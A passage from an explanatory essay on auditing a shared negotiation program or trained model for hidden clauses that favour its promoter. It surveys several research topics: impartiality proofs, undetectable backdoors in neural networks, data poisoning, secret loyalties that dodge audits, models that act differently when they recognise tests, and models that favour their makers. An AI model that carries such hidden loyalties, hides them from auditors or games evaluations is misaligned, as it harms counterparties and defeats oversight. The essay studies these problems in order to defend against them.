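The promoter could instead be required to prove a theorem about the design. A suitable theorem might be that exchanging the two companies' positions exchanges their payoffs, which Tarn's signature clause would make false. Adopters would not have to guess where a clause might be or wait for Vik to find a shorter program. But the proof has to be about the code that runs. A proof about an idealised version of Åkesson's program, in which `float_t` meant the same thing in every file, would have been valid but missed the flaw.

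The shortest program may not have the shortest proof, since clever compression can make code harder to reason about. Suppose a 10-line version of Halfload needs a 1,000-line proof, while a 30-line version needs only a 50-line proof. Osei should prefer the 30-line version. A computer could check either proof, but people can follow the shorter one, and an agent with a tight limit on its own search is more likely to find it.

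## Reading, testing and proving that a program is impartial

Osei can examine Halfload without knowing how Tarn chose it. It can run trials, ask for a proof about the code, have somebody read the code, or check the results of real meetings. Which method would work depends on the kind of clause, and especially on whether Osei can produce the trigger.

### Trial runs

If a clause fires in a share *p* of meetings, the probability that it never fires in *n* trials resembling real meetings is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if Osei runs 1,000 such trials and the clause never fires, Osei can be 95% confident that it fires in at most 0.3% of such meetings. If the trigger is a load number ending in 77, 300 trials with random load numbers have about a 95% chance of setting it off at least once.

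The bound holds only for meetings like the ones in the trials. Osei can't produce a valid signature, so even a million clean trials would give no bound on how often the signature clause fires against Tarn.

To find label checks, Osei can do much better than random trials by running the same meeting twice and changing only the owner's label. It could take a program that always defects and add "TARN-7" to the beginning of one copy. A genuine FairBot defects against both copies, while the tampered one cooperates with the labelled copy, so two runs are enough. If the clause looks for developer number 417, Osei can find it by trying all 1,000 numbers in the industry's register. The swap has to include everything that identifies a company, such as account names and the format of its load numbers, but it can't include a signature.

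Swapping labels also fails to detect any bias that doesn't depend on the companies' names. If Halfload gives €60 to whichever company supplies the lorry, the split stays the same when the companies exchange names but not lorries. To measure that bias, Osei would have to run Halfload on records of actual loads and add up what each company gets.

### When tests cannot support cooperation

Osei may also want to test Tarn's agents before trusting them. The first section's theorem on partly readable programs, by Duclaux and colleagues, shows that a test can achieve little if the other side can tell it from a real meeting. The theorem applies when both players have *undetectable deviations*, meaning that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. Players who don't randomise can then reach only the equilibria of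 the ordinary game.

Suppose Tarn's and Osei's programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tarn replaces its program with one that looks the same to Osei's program but defects. Osei's program receives the same information, so it still cooperates, and Tarn gets 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. Cooperation fails in this game even if only Tarn can deviate undetectably, because Tarn's program must then defect in any equilibrium of this kind, and Osei does better by defecting too.

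Tarn has this freedom only if every group of programs that look alike to Osei contains at least one program for each possible action. If Osei's program can read the opponent's exact code, each program is in a group of its own, so Tarn loses this freedom.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of *black-box testing*, in which the tester sees only a program's responses to chosen inputs. Tarn's agent can pass every test and behave differently on all other inputs. Testing can deter this only if the agent cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. The researchers note the same problem with AI systems that recognise when somebody is evaluating them. Osei could make its tests harder to recognise by arranging them through the usual freight exchange, with ordinary load numbers and real lorries. That would help against a deceptive agent on Tarn's side, but not against a signature clause in Osei's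 own copy, because Tarn decides when to present the signature.

### Equal treatment as a theorem

A proof can cover inputs that Osei cannot produce, but somebody first has to define impartiality. One reasonable definition is that a program is impartial if it treats two opponents alike whenever they behave alike.

Barasz and colleagues studied a precise version of impartiality. They call two programs *behaviorally equivalent* if Peano Arithmetic proves that both take the same action against each opponent. A program is impartial in this sense if Peano Arithmetic proves that it takes the same action against any two behaviorally equivalent programs.

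All *modal agents* have this property. A modal agent decides only by whether it can prove certain statements about what its opponent does, either to the agent itself or to a fixed set of simpler programs. FairBot relies on one such statement and PrudentBot on two. Suppose PrudentBot meets two opponents, A and B, that are provably equivalent:

1. PrudentBot's choice depends only on whether it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.
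2. Because A and B are provably equivalent, each of these statements is provably true of A exactly when it is true of B.
3. Anyone with a proof about A can therefore turn it into a proof about B by adding the proof that they are equivalent.
4. The same searches succeed for both opponents, so PrudentBot treats them alike.

The third step makes the proof longer. A program with a limited search could find the proof about A but reach its limit before finding the one about B, so it is guaranteed to be impartial only when the limit is high enough to find both.

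The word "provably" also matters. A program that defects unless it finds a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic will always defect if there is no contradiction, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this. A modal agent that cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will defect would therefore cooperate with an ordinary defector and defect against this program.

The theorem excludes the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, since that program defects against a rewritten version that behaves identically. It also means that no modal agent can contain the "TARN-7" clause or the exception for developer 417, because adding a label to a program doesn't change how the program acts. A modal agent can't contain the signature clause either, because a signature is not a fact about how the opponent acts towards other programs.

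A handshake can still work if it consists of behavior. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, a modal agent that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with an unconditional defector. Few sensible programs cooperate with such a defector, so Tarn's agents could do so to recognise each other. They would lose a point whenever they met a real defector, getting 0 instead of 1. More generally, if two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Tarn could therefore write a clause that checks for an odd pattern of responses to several rarely used programs, much as Southampton's team recognised an odd series of opening moves. But a rival that copied the pattern would get the same treatment, so Tarn could not keep the benefit for itself.

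An impartial program may still be unsafe. JustBot is a modal agent and treats equivalent opponents alike, but an opponent can exploit it by recognising the text of JustBot's fixed copy of FairBot. Osei would also need to prove that no opponent can defect while Osei's program cooperates.

A bargaining rule can also be impartial between owners without being fair. The 60/40 rule treats every lorry owner alike, and if two companies swap positions, they swap payoffs. Tarn could honestly prove this and still collect most of the €60 shares.

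### What computers have checked

Proofs about programs that reason about each other are long and easy to get wrong, so it makes sense to check them by computer. Duclaux and colleagues produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in two months, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. The proofs have no gaps and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anyone relying on them still has to trust Lean, the ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean, and an existing library of mathematical logic. This would be a large improvement for Osei, who could read ten definitions much more easily than 159,000 lines.

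A checked proof shows that a program is impartial only if impartiality is what it proves. The language these programs are written in includes an instruction that tests whether the opponent is literally a particular program. CupodTrollBot uses it to single out CUPOD, yet a computer can verify theorems about CupodTrollBot as well as it can about FairBot. Adopters could ban this instruction in a shared design, and a simple search of the code would find any use of it.

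One of their verified results suggests how one might prove that a program is impartial between owners. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs, including in the statements they try to prove, swaps the actions they take. The swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, and the researchers used this symmetry to work out what happens when the two meet. A proof about Halfload could swap two companies' names in the same way and show that the payoffs depend on the companies' positions rather than their names.

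Other projects have made related results checkable. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Berns that formalized modal agents in Lean, without limits on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with limited searches and all 45 pairings between them, including self-pairings. The paper proves the outcomes by hand, then presents an AI system that turns plain descriptions of strategies into verified theorems. The system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. If such systems can handle bargaining programs, the effort of proving a design's properties may not be a good reason to publish it without a proof.

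In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras considers agents whose code nobody can read. The agents commit to their actions through a shared wrapper. They play the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but defecting is safer for a player who doubts the other. Ondras proves that, with the wrapper, committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect. The guarantee depends on an *oracle*, a component that the proof assumes is truthful. If Tarn ran the oracle, Osei would be relying on Tarn again.

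All these proofs concern cooperation and defection. A proof for Halfload would also have to cover how money is divided, along with the axioms, constants and default settings that the kit uses.

### Reading the code

Without a proof that a program is impartial, somebody has to read it. Experiments with planted flaws give some idea of how often readers find them, although none of these experiments used a cooperation program.

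In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) showed 14 people the code of an AI model with a planted back door. Nobody noticed it without a hint. After the researchers warned them that there might be a back door, only one person found it, and several flagged harmless code. The researchers treat the study as qualitative evidence, not as an estimate of how often reviewers succeed.

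AI reviewers did much better on a larger and different task. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers plant 1,088 exploitable memory bugs in widely used C and C++ libraries. Three AI reviewers then tried to find and repair the bugs, and the researchers reran each attack to see whether it still worked. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%. The reviewers missed at most 2.3% of the bugs in the easiest of three settings, but 17% to 24% when the attacker could spread a bug over a long series of changes.

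Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (*Not In My Git Yard*, 2026) tested a tool called Lily that runs code instead of reading it. Lily feeds a new version of a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests to the operating system that is unusual for the new version and did not occur with the old one. The researchers planted back doors, some copied from real attacks, in 13 open-source programs.

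Tarn might distribute only the compiled program, which is harder to examine. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search compiled network software for back doors with professional analysis tools. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists the results for models released up to early 2026, and none of those models found even half of the back doors.

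| Search | Planted flaws found | False alarms on clean code |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers, source code (Yang and colleagues) | 85–91% | not measured |
| Lily, single changes (Kokkonis and colleagues) | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily, whole releases (Kokkonis and colleagues) | 83% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled code (Quesma) | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex at its "xhigh" setting, compiled code (Quesma) | 46% | 0% |

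The false-alarm rates in the table matter as much as the detection rates. If one release in 1,000 contains a back door and Lily checks 100,000 releases, then at the table's rates the check would find 83 of the 100 back doors and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. Language models can have the same problem. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested 13 models on 370 malicious packages and 3,700 harmless ones. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged harmless ones too. Average F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious packages found with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 depending on the model.

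These rates are probably too optimistic for Halfload. A memory bug crashes a program, and many back doors open a connection or run a command that the program normally wouldn't, but accepting €30 instead of €50 does none of these things. Both offers would probably use the same operating-system requests, so Lily would have little to detect. Lily also looks for changes between versions, so a clause in Halfload's first release would be part of the baseline. The signature clause relies on a cryptographic check on its trigger, which Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge can keep the automatic inputs from reaching a back door.

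Readers have an advantage with that clause because they can see that a valid signature leads to a concession, and ask why, without having to trigger it. So Osei should tell its reviewers what Halfload is supposed to do and have them explain every condition that affects a payoff. A reviewer told only to "find anything malicious" may not know that the split should always be even.

A second reviewer from another company also seems worthwhile. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and fewer than 3% of the attacks got past all three reviewers. Reviewers that caught the bug more often wrote their own test inputs. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60% of the reviews where it missed the bug, compared with 27% of the reviews where it caught the bug. Running the project's existing tests did not help. These findings are correlations, since a reviewer that already suspects a bug has more reason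 to write a test, but they suggest that Osei shouldn't rely on the tests that come with Tarn's kit.

### Records of real meetings

Even if Osei can neither trigger nor recognise a clause, it must affect some outcomes to earn Tarn anything. Those outcomes are easy to check when the published rule fixes the result exactly. If Halfload is supposed to split every saving evenly, one record of Osei accepting €30 of a €100 saving is enough to start an investigation.

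Statistics become necessary when honest meetings can go wrong too. Suppose lost messages and breakdowns make it look as though Tarn's agent defected in 2% of meetings. A clause that lets Tarn exploit Osei now and then raises the rate to 5%. Osei wants at most a 5% chance of suspecting an honest partner and at least an 80% chance of noticing the clause. The usual formula gives the number of meetings it needs:

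*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula is approximate because defections come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives about 225 meetings, with an alarm at nine or more apparent defections.

Tarn could avoid suspicion for longer by using the clause less often. The required number of meetings grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates:

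| Apparent defections with the clause | Meetings needed | Time at 10 meetings a week | Tarn's extra points per meeting | Tarn's extra points by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 4 months | 0.03 | 6 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 2.7 years | 0.01 | 14 |
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 10 years | 0.005 | 26 |

Each use earns Tarn one extra point, as before. By cutting the excess from 3% to 0.5%, Tarn gives up five sixths of its extra income, and the remaining gain is under 0.2% of the 3 points it would get honestly. But it can expect to collect more in total before Osei is likely to notice. A promoter therefore benefits from restraint only if it is patient and expects the design to remain popular for years.

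Adopters can remove much of this advantage by combining their records. If 100 companies each meet Tarn ten times a week, together they will have 5,200 meetings in just over five weeks. They would have to show one another how their deals with Tarn turned out, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

Tarn could also use the clause only on a few very valuable loads, which a count of defections would barely reflect. Osei should therefore examine each of its largest losses.

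A significant result would not prove that there is a clause, because Tarn's lorries might be older and break down more often. If Osei runs the same test on 50 honest partners, it should expect to wrongly suspect two or three. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% per partner would raise the number of meetings needed from 190 to about 420. Checking after every meeting and stopping at the first bad result would also produce more false alarms, unless the test corrects for repeated checking. A statistical alarm is best used to decide whose meetings to examine closely.

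### Who would look

*ROSA* (2025), which presents an automated tool for finding back doors, describes checking software for them as so difficult that people either skip it or need an expert to inspect the code at length. Halfload's adopters might also skip it because each is waiting for another to pay. Suppose a clause would cost each of 100 adopters €1,000 a year, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that such a clause exists. The expected loss is €100 a year for each company and €10,000 for all of them, so a €5,000 audit would be worthwhile for the group but not for any single company. A trade association or an insurer that covers many adopters would have a better reason to commission it.

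The publisher of a rival design also has a strong motive, but it has a motive to exaggerate too. Its accusations would be more credible if it had to show the clause working. It can publish the trigger if that is a label or a handshake. It can't do this for a signature clause, but it could replace Tarn's public key with its own and show that the altered copy gives way to its signatures. Researchers demonstrated the weakness in Juniper's devices in a similar way, by installing their own constant. Such a demonstration would prove that whoever holds the matching private key can exploit the program, but not that Tarn has ever done so.

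A *bounty*, a reward for the first person to report a flaw, could attract people who have no stake in freight. I found no bounty for finding tilts in cooperation programs. The reward Valsorda offered for the phrases behind NIST's seeds is a partial precedent, and it took three years to produce an answer. The right amount depends on what else a finder could do with the discovery. Someone who finds a copyable label could use it against every adopter, so a bounty has to compete with those profits. Someone who finds a signature clause can't use it, but might sell their silence to Tarn. The adopters could make that less tempting by paying for several independent searches, since Tarn would then have to buy the silence of everyone who found the clause.

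Independent reimplementation may be the best protection for a proof-based design. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other languages, so the adopters could hire programmers who have never seen Tarn's code to rewrite it from its published description. The new version would not contain a label check or signature clause from Tarn's version unless the description included it, but it would inherit any flaw in the description or in any axioms or library that both versions shared.

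Osei could install the new version, or it could keep Tarn's version in control and send the new one a copy of every message Tarn's version receives, including signatures that Osei could never have made. If the two versions disagreed about a meeting, Osei would have the exact input on which they differed, perhaps after a single use of the clause. This works only if both versions answer the same question about the opponent. An opponent that recognises programs by their exact text may treat the two versions differently, in which case the correct answer for each would be different.

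## When the shared default is a trained model

So far Halfload has been a program that somebody can read. Most agents now in use are language models that a company has given a *prompt*, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and connected to tools such as email and a booking system. Their decisions come from the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no group of them can be read as "split evenly". If Tarn trained a model to negotiate freight and published its weights as Halfload, Osei could download every number and still not know what rule the model followed.

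If the shared default were a trained model, reviewers could no longer explain every condition that affects a payoff, and Vik could not delete a suspicious line and publish a shorter version. FairBot would have to prove something about a large network's output, which Cooper and colleagues think may be impossible. Osei could still run trials and keep records, because these only require observing the model's behavior. But trials can't reveal a trigger that only Tarn can produce, and cryptographers have proved that a trained model can contain such a trigger.

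### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. A model that accepts or rejects freight offers is also a classifier, so Tarn could in principle do the same.

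They call a back door undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Like most encryption, the guarantee depends on certain calculations being too hard to carry out. It covers only inspection of the model, so Osei's log would still record that its agent had accepted €30.

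If testers can only submit inputs and see the answers, the company can plant such a back door in any classifier. Like Tarn's signature clause, the added component looks for a digital signature, here in the details of the input, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the tampered and original classifiers differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make another. However, the proof doesn't rule out that a tester with the weights could notice the component.

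Their proofs for testers with full access, including the weights and the training data, cover two simple kinds of model, one using a method called Random Fourier Features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Both begin with random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For Random Fourier Features, detecting the pattern would require solving problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie newer encryption methods. For the single-layer network, it would require finding a *planted clique*, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

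Later constructions cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models that have undergone *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program's workings without changing what it does. This requires strong cryptographic assumptions. Even an honest model must be obfuscated, so Osei could protect itself by refusing obfuscated models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) discusses another construction for language models. No efficient tester can find its trigger, even with the weights, but it does not fully conceal that a back door exists.

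In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted back doors in ordinary image classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on one standard image dataset, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing at spotting them. Their proof of undetectability compares the tampered classifier with a clean one whose weights contain added random noise. Someone who had the original weights could therefore tell that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

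*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee that a back door will go undetected, since even a tester with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. The result covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer and certain limits on the later layers. The back door lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Tarn might use this to make a poor offer look like a good one to Osei's model, although it would also have to make the altered offer pass as ordinary freight data.

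Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently produce more effective deceptive inputs than the key holder can. The back door would still be hidden, but it would give Tarn no special advantage.

### Control of the data is not enough

In these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a promoter that can only add examples to someone else's training data has less power. It shows that if a back door's trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the rule can't be both easy to plant and infeasible to reconstruct.

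A training procedure that installs a rule from examples is also a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender who has the model's weights, knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run it again and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, as the rule for recognising valid signatures should be, the attacker can't plant it this way either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, both attack and reconstruction succeeded when the secret was learnable and stayed at chance when it was not.

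Tarn would therefore need more control to use its signature clause in a model than it gets by publishing tutorials for other companies' models to learn from. But the possibility of reconstruction is little comfort to Osei, because it would need examples of the trigger and might get them only by losing money in many meetings and working out which of them to suspect.

### Removing a back door without finding it

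An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their methods avoid running the model directly on an input that an attacker may have prepared.

As a simplified example of a linear rule, suppose the model should award Osei half of any saving, and Tarn has prepared a load that saves €100 and triggers a concession. Instead of submitting Tarn's load, Osei picks a random amount, say €37, and asks the model about ordinary loads that save €137 and €37. It gets €68.50 and €18.50, and the difference is the correct award of €50. Osei can repeat this with other random amounts and take the median to protect itself against occasional wrong answers.

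Their proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear rule, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also require the model to be right on most inputs. If Halfload always gave Osei 40%, the two answers would be €54.80 and €14.80, and the difference would be €40, so the method would preserve the bias. If the correct rule is as simple as half the saving, Osei could write it down and do without the model. No one has identified a comparable structure in ordinary-language negotiation. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence for real models.

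Osei could instead train the model further on its own records, but this may not erase a back door. The signature-based back doors of 2022 survive such training, and Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their own back doors inconsistently. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. For example, rounding every amount to the nearest ten euros would destroy a trigger in the cents but not one in the delivery address.

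### Models with a hidden loyalty

A program's hidden clause needs a condition that somebody has written down, but a model might judge for itself when it could help Tarn. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a *secret loyalty* if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people affected. The loyalty may appear only under narrow conditions or influence every interaction, and the model may have one fixed response or choose among many. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

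Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when users showed certain extreme views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user didn't show those views or the subject was another politician.

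They then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal the loyalty, such as asking directly and supplying the beginning of an answer. None worked when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the activating condition. When the auditor knew the politician, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than 17% of any model's answers. An automated auditor that held whole conversations could reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones only when it knew both the politician and the condition. The tests were small, and the loyalty was so narrow that audit conversations seldom activated it.

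Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When one in eight training examples was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. That would be enough to prompt an investigation, but Osei could check the data only if Tarn released all of it.

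In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of behaviors. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internal activity were less effective overall.

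The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest. These figures may overstate the investigator's ability, since it had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Every model had a planted behavior, so the figures do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model.

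One planted behavior resembles a clause in Tarn's favour. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treated everyone else normally. The investigator seldom discovered this by chatting with the model. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, because the model repeatedly wrote users who worked at Anthropic.

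Osei has an advantage over most auditors because it already knows whom to suspect. It can swap company names in trial negotiations and compare the results, the same test it could use to find label checks in a program. It would still have to guess what else activates the loyalty, such as a particular route or an unusually valuable cargo.

### Poisoned data that needs clean data

Tarn might publish sample negotiations for other companies to train on, instead of a finished model. Osei could test the samples by training a small model on them and looking for odd behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows why a clean result would not prove the samples safe.

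Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Repeating Michael's lists alone for the same number of training steps did not have this effect.

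The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either one. It mostly attributes it to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without any sign of German, so training shifts the association to the name. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean ones, the share of the behavior that appears in conversations with Michael is

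*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to tie the behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 76%.

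A smaller version of the effect appeared with harmful behavior. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that asked for such behavior. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained only on the cheating examples and 15.7% of the time when most of its training examples were clean. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near that of the model without this training.

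In the German experiment, general instruction data could not replace the matching lists, and the effect disappeared when all the names were removed. About 500 poisoned examples were needed even with 100,000 clean ones. The language experiments fine-tuned two small models, so they do not show what would happen in larger models or in training from scratch.

Nobody has tried this with bargaining data, but Osei's own negotiation records would be the kind of closely matched clean data that could strengthen a poisoned sample. Osei should therefore test a model trained on the complete mixture. Osei could also standardise company names and message formats before combining the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this step but have not tested it as a general defence.

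### Do models already favour their own side?

A model can be biased toward someone without anyone planting the bias. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that the behavior was unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

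To look for a more general pattern, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means even-handed and 1 means always favourable to the model's own maker and always unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear partiality. At each of the other four companies, the newest model was the least partial, either because the problem is shrinking or because newer models are better at recognising tests.

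Forecasts can shift too, though not always in the maker's favour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged one AI company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, its maker.

These studies are about opinions, while a bargaining agent's treatment of its counterpart affects money. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a closer case, in which models are told how similar their counterpart is before they play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A similarity score can lead models to cooperate, but they differ drastically in how they respond. The data the score was based on made little or no difference. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high. If these results carry over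 to business, Tarn could gain from supplying the similarity scores, whether or not they were accurate.

Recognising a copy is a different ability from responding to a label. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) examines self-recognition in a repeated public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. It cites earlier work reporting that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own text. A model could also favour its own text without recognising it, because the text has the qualities it usually rates highly. A researcher could test whether the preference depends on the name or the writing by putting one model's name on another model's text.

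A model that favours its copies does not necessarily favour its developer. If Tarn and Osei use the same model, both would benefit from this favouritism, and Vik, which uses another, would lose. Vik would then have a reason to switch to the popular model even if its own model bargained better.

None of these results shows that a company planted a preference. Finke and Casper suggest that the developer might have intended the partiality or caused it by accident, perhaps by training on its employees' writing, or that the model might have developed it by itself. Their experiment can't tell these apart. Showing that a clause was planted requires evidence that somebody decided to plant it, such as training records or a trigger that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. Osei loses the same amount whatever the cause, so it should act on a measured bias before knowing why it exists, but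 it shouldn't accuse Tarn of fraud on that evidence alone.

### What an adopter can check

Swapping names is a good first test, but a model's offers vary, so two runs are no longer enough. Suppose Osei's share of a €100 saving varies with a standard deviation of €10, and Osei wants an 80% chance of detecting that it gets €2 less from Tarn than from others. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 390 trials under Tarn's name and 390 under other names. To detect a difference of €0.50, it needs about 6,300 under each.

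| Check | What it can find or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same negotiation under different company names | Favouritism towards a named company, planted or not | A trigger that only the promoter can produce |
| Questioning by an AI investigator | Behavior that appears in ordinary conversation | Many narrow loyalties |
| Reading the training data | Openly partial examples | Harmless-looking data and direct changes to the weights |
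| Comparison with an unrelated model on real offers | Unusual concessions | A bias that both models share |
| A fixed limit outside the model | Any deal below the limit | Losses within the limit |

The last check is probably the most valuable. Osei can let the model write messages and suggest terms, but have a short ordinary program reject any deal that gives Osei less than €45 of a €100 saving. Even a perfect back door could then cost Osei only €5 a deal compared with an even split, and Osei would not have to find the trigger. The limit has to cover every action that spends money, since a model that can also issue refunds could get around it. It also works less well where the value of a deal is hard to measure, such as when agents negotiate priority at a loading dock.

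### Simplicity without readable code

No established simplicity norm exists for weights, and the obvious ones would not help much. Preferring the smallest adequate model would offer little protection, since Lamerton and Roger installed their loyalty equally well in models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Where the full-access proofs apply, neither compressed file size nor any other efficiently calculated score can reliably separate tampered weights from untampered ones, because such a score would itself be an efficient test for the back door, which those proofs rule out. Even Kolmogorov complexity would hardly help for the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study.

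A norm could instead apply to the *recipe* for the weights. Tarn would publish a short training program and its data, then take the random seed from a lottery held afterward. The recipe would then describe billions of weights, and anyone who repeated the training could find any unexplained difference. The full-access constructions of 2022 tamper only with the random numbers, so a public seed would block them. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the randomness, and that cryptographic proofs could let them avoid repeating the training. Producing these proofs would take the trainer considerably more computation than the training itself.

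A recipe norm would still allow poisoned data, and it would be hard to apply if Tarn started from another company's model and did not know that model's recipe. Repeating the training exactly also requires software and hardware that give the same result each time. Adopters could more easily apply a simplicity norm to the part of the agent that commits money, where the model should not decide how to divide the saving if ten readable lines of code can do it.
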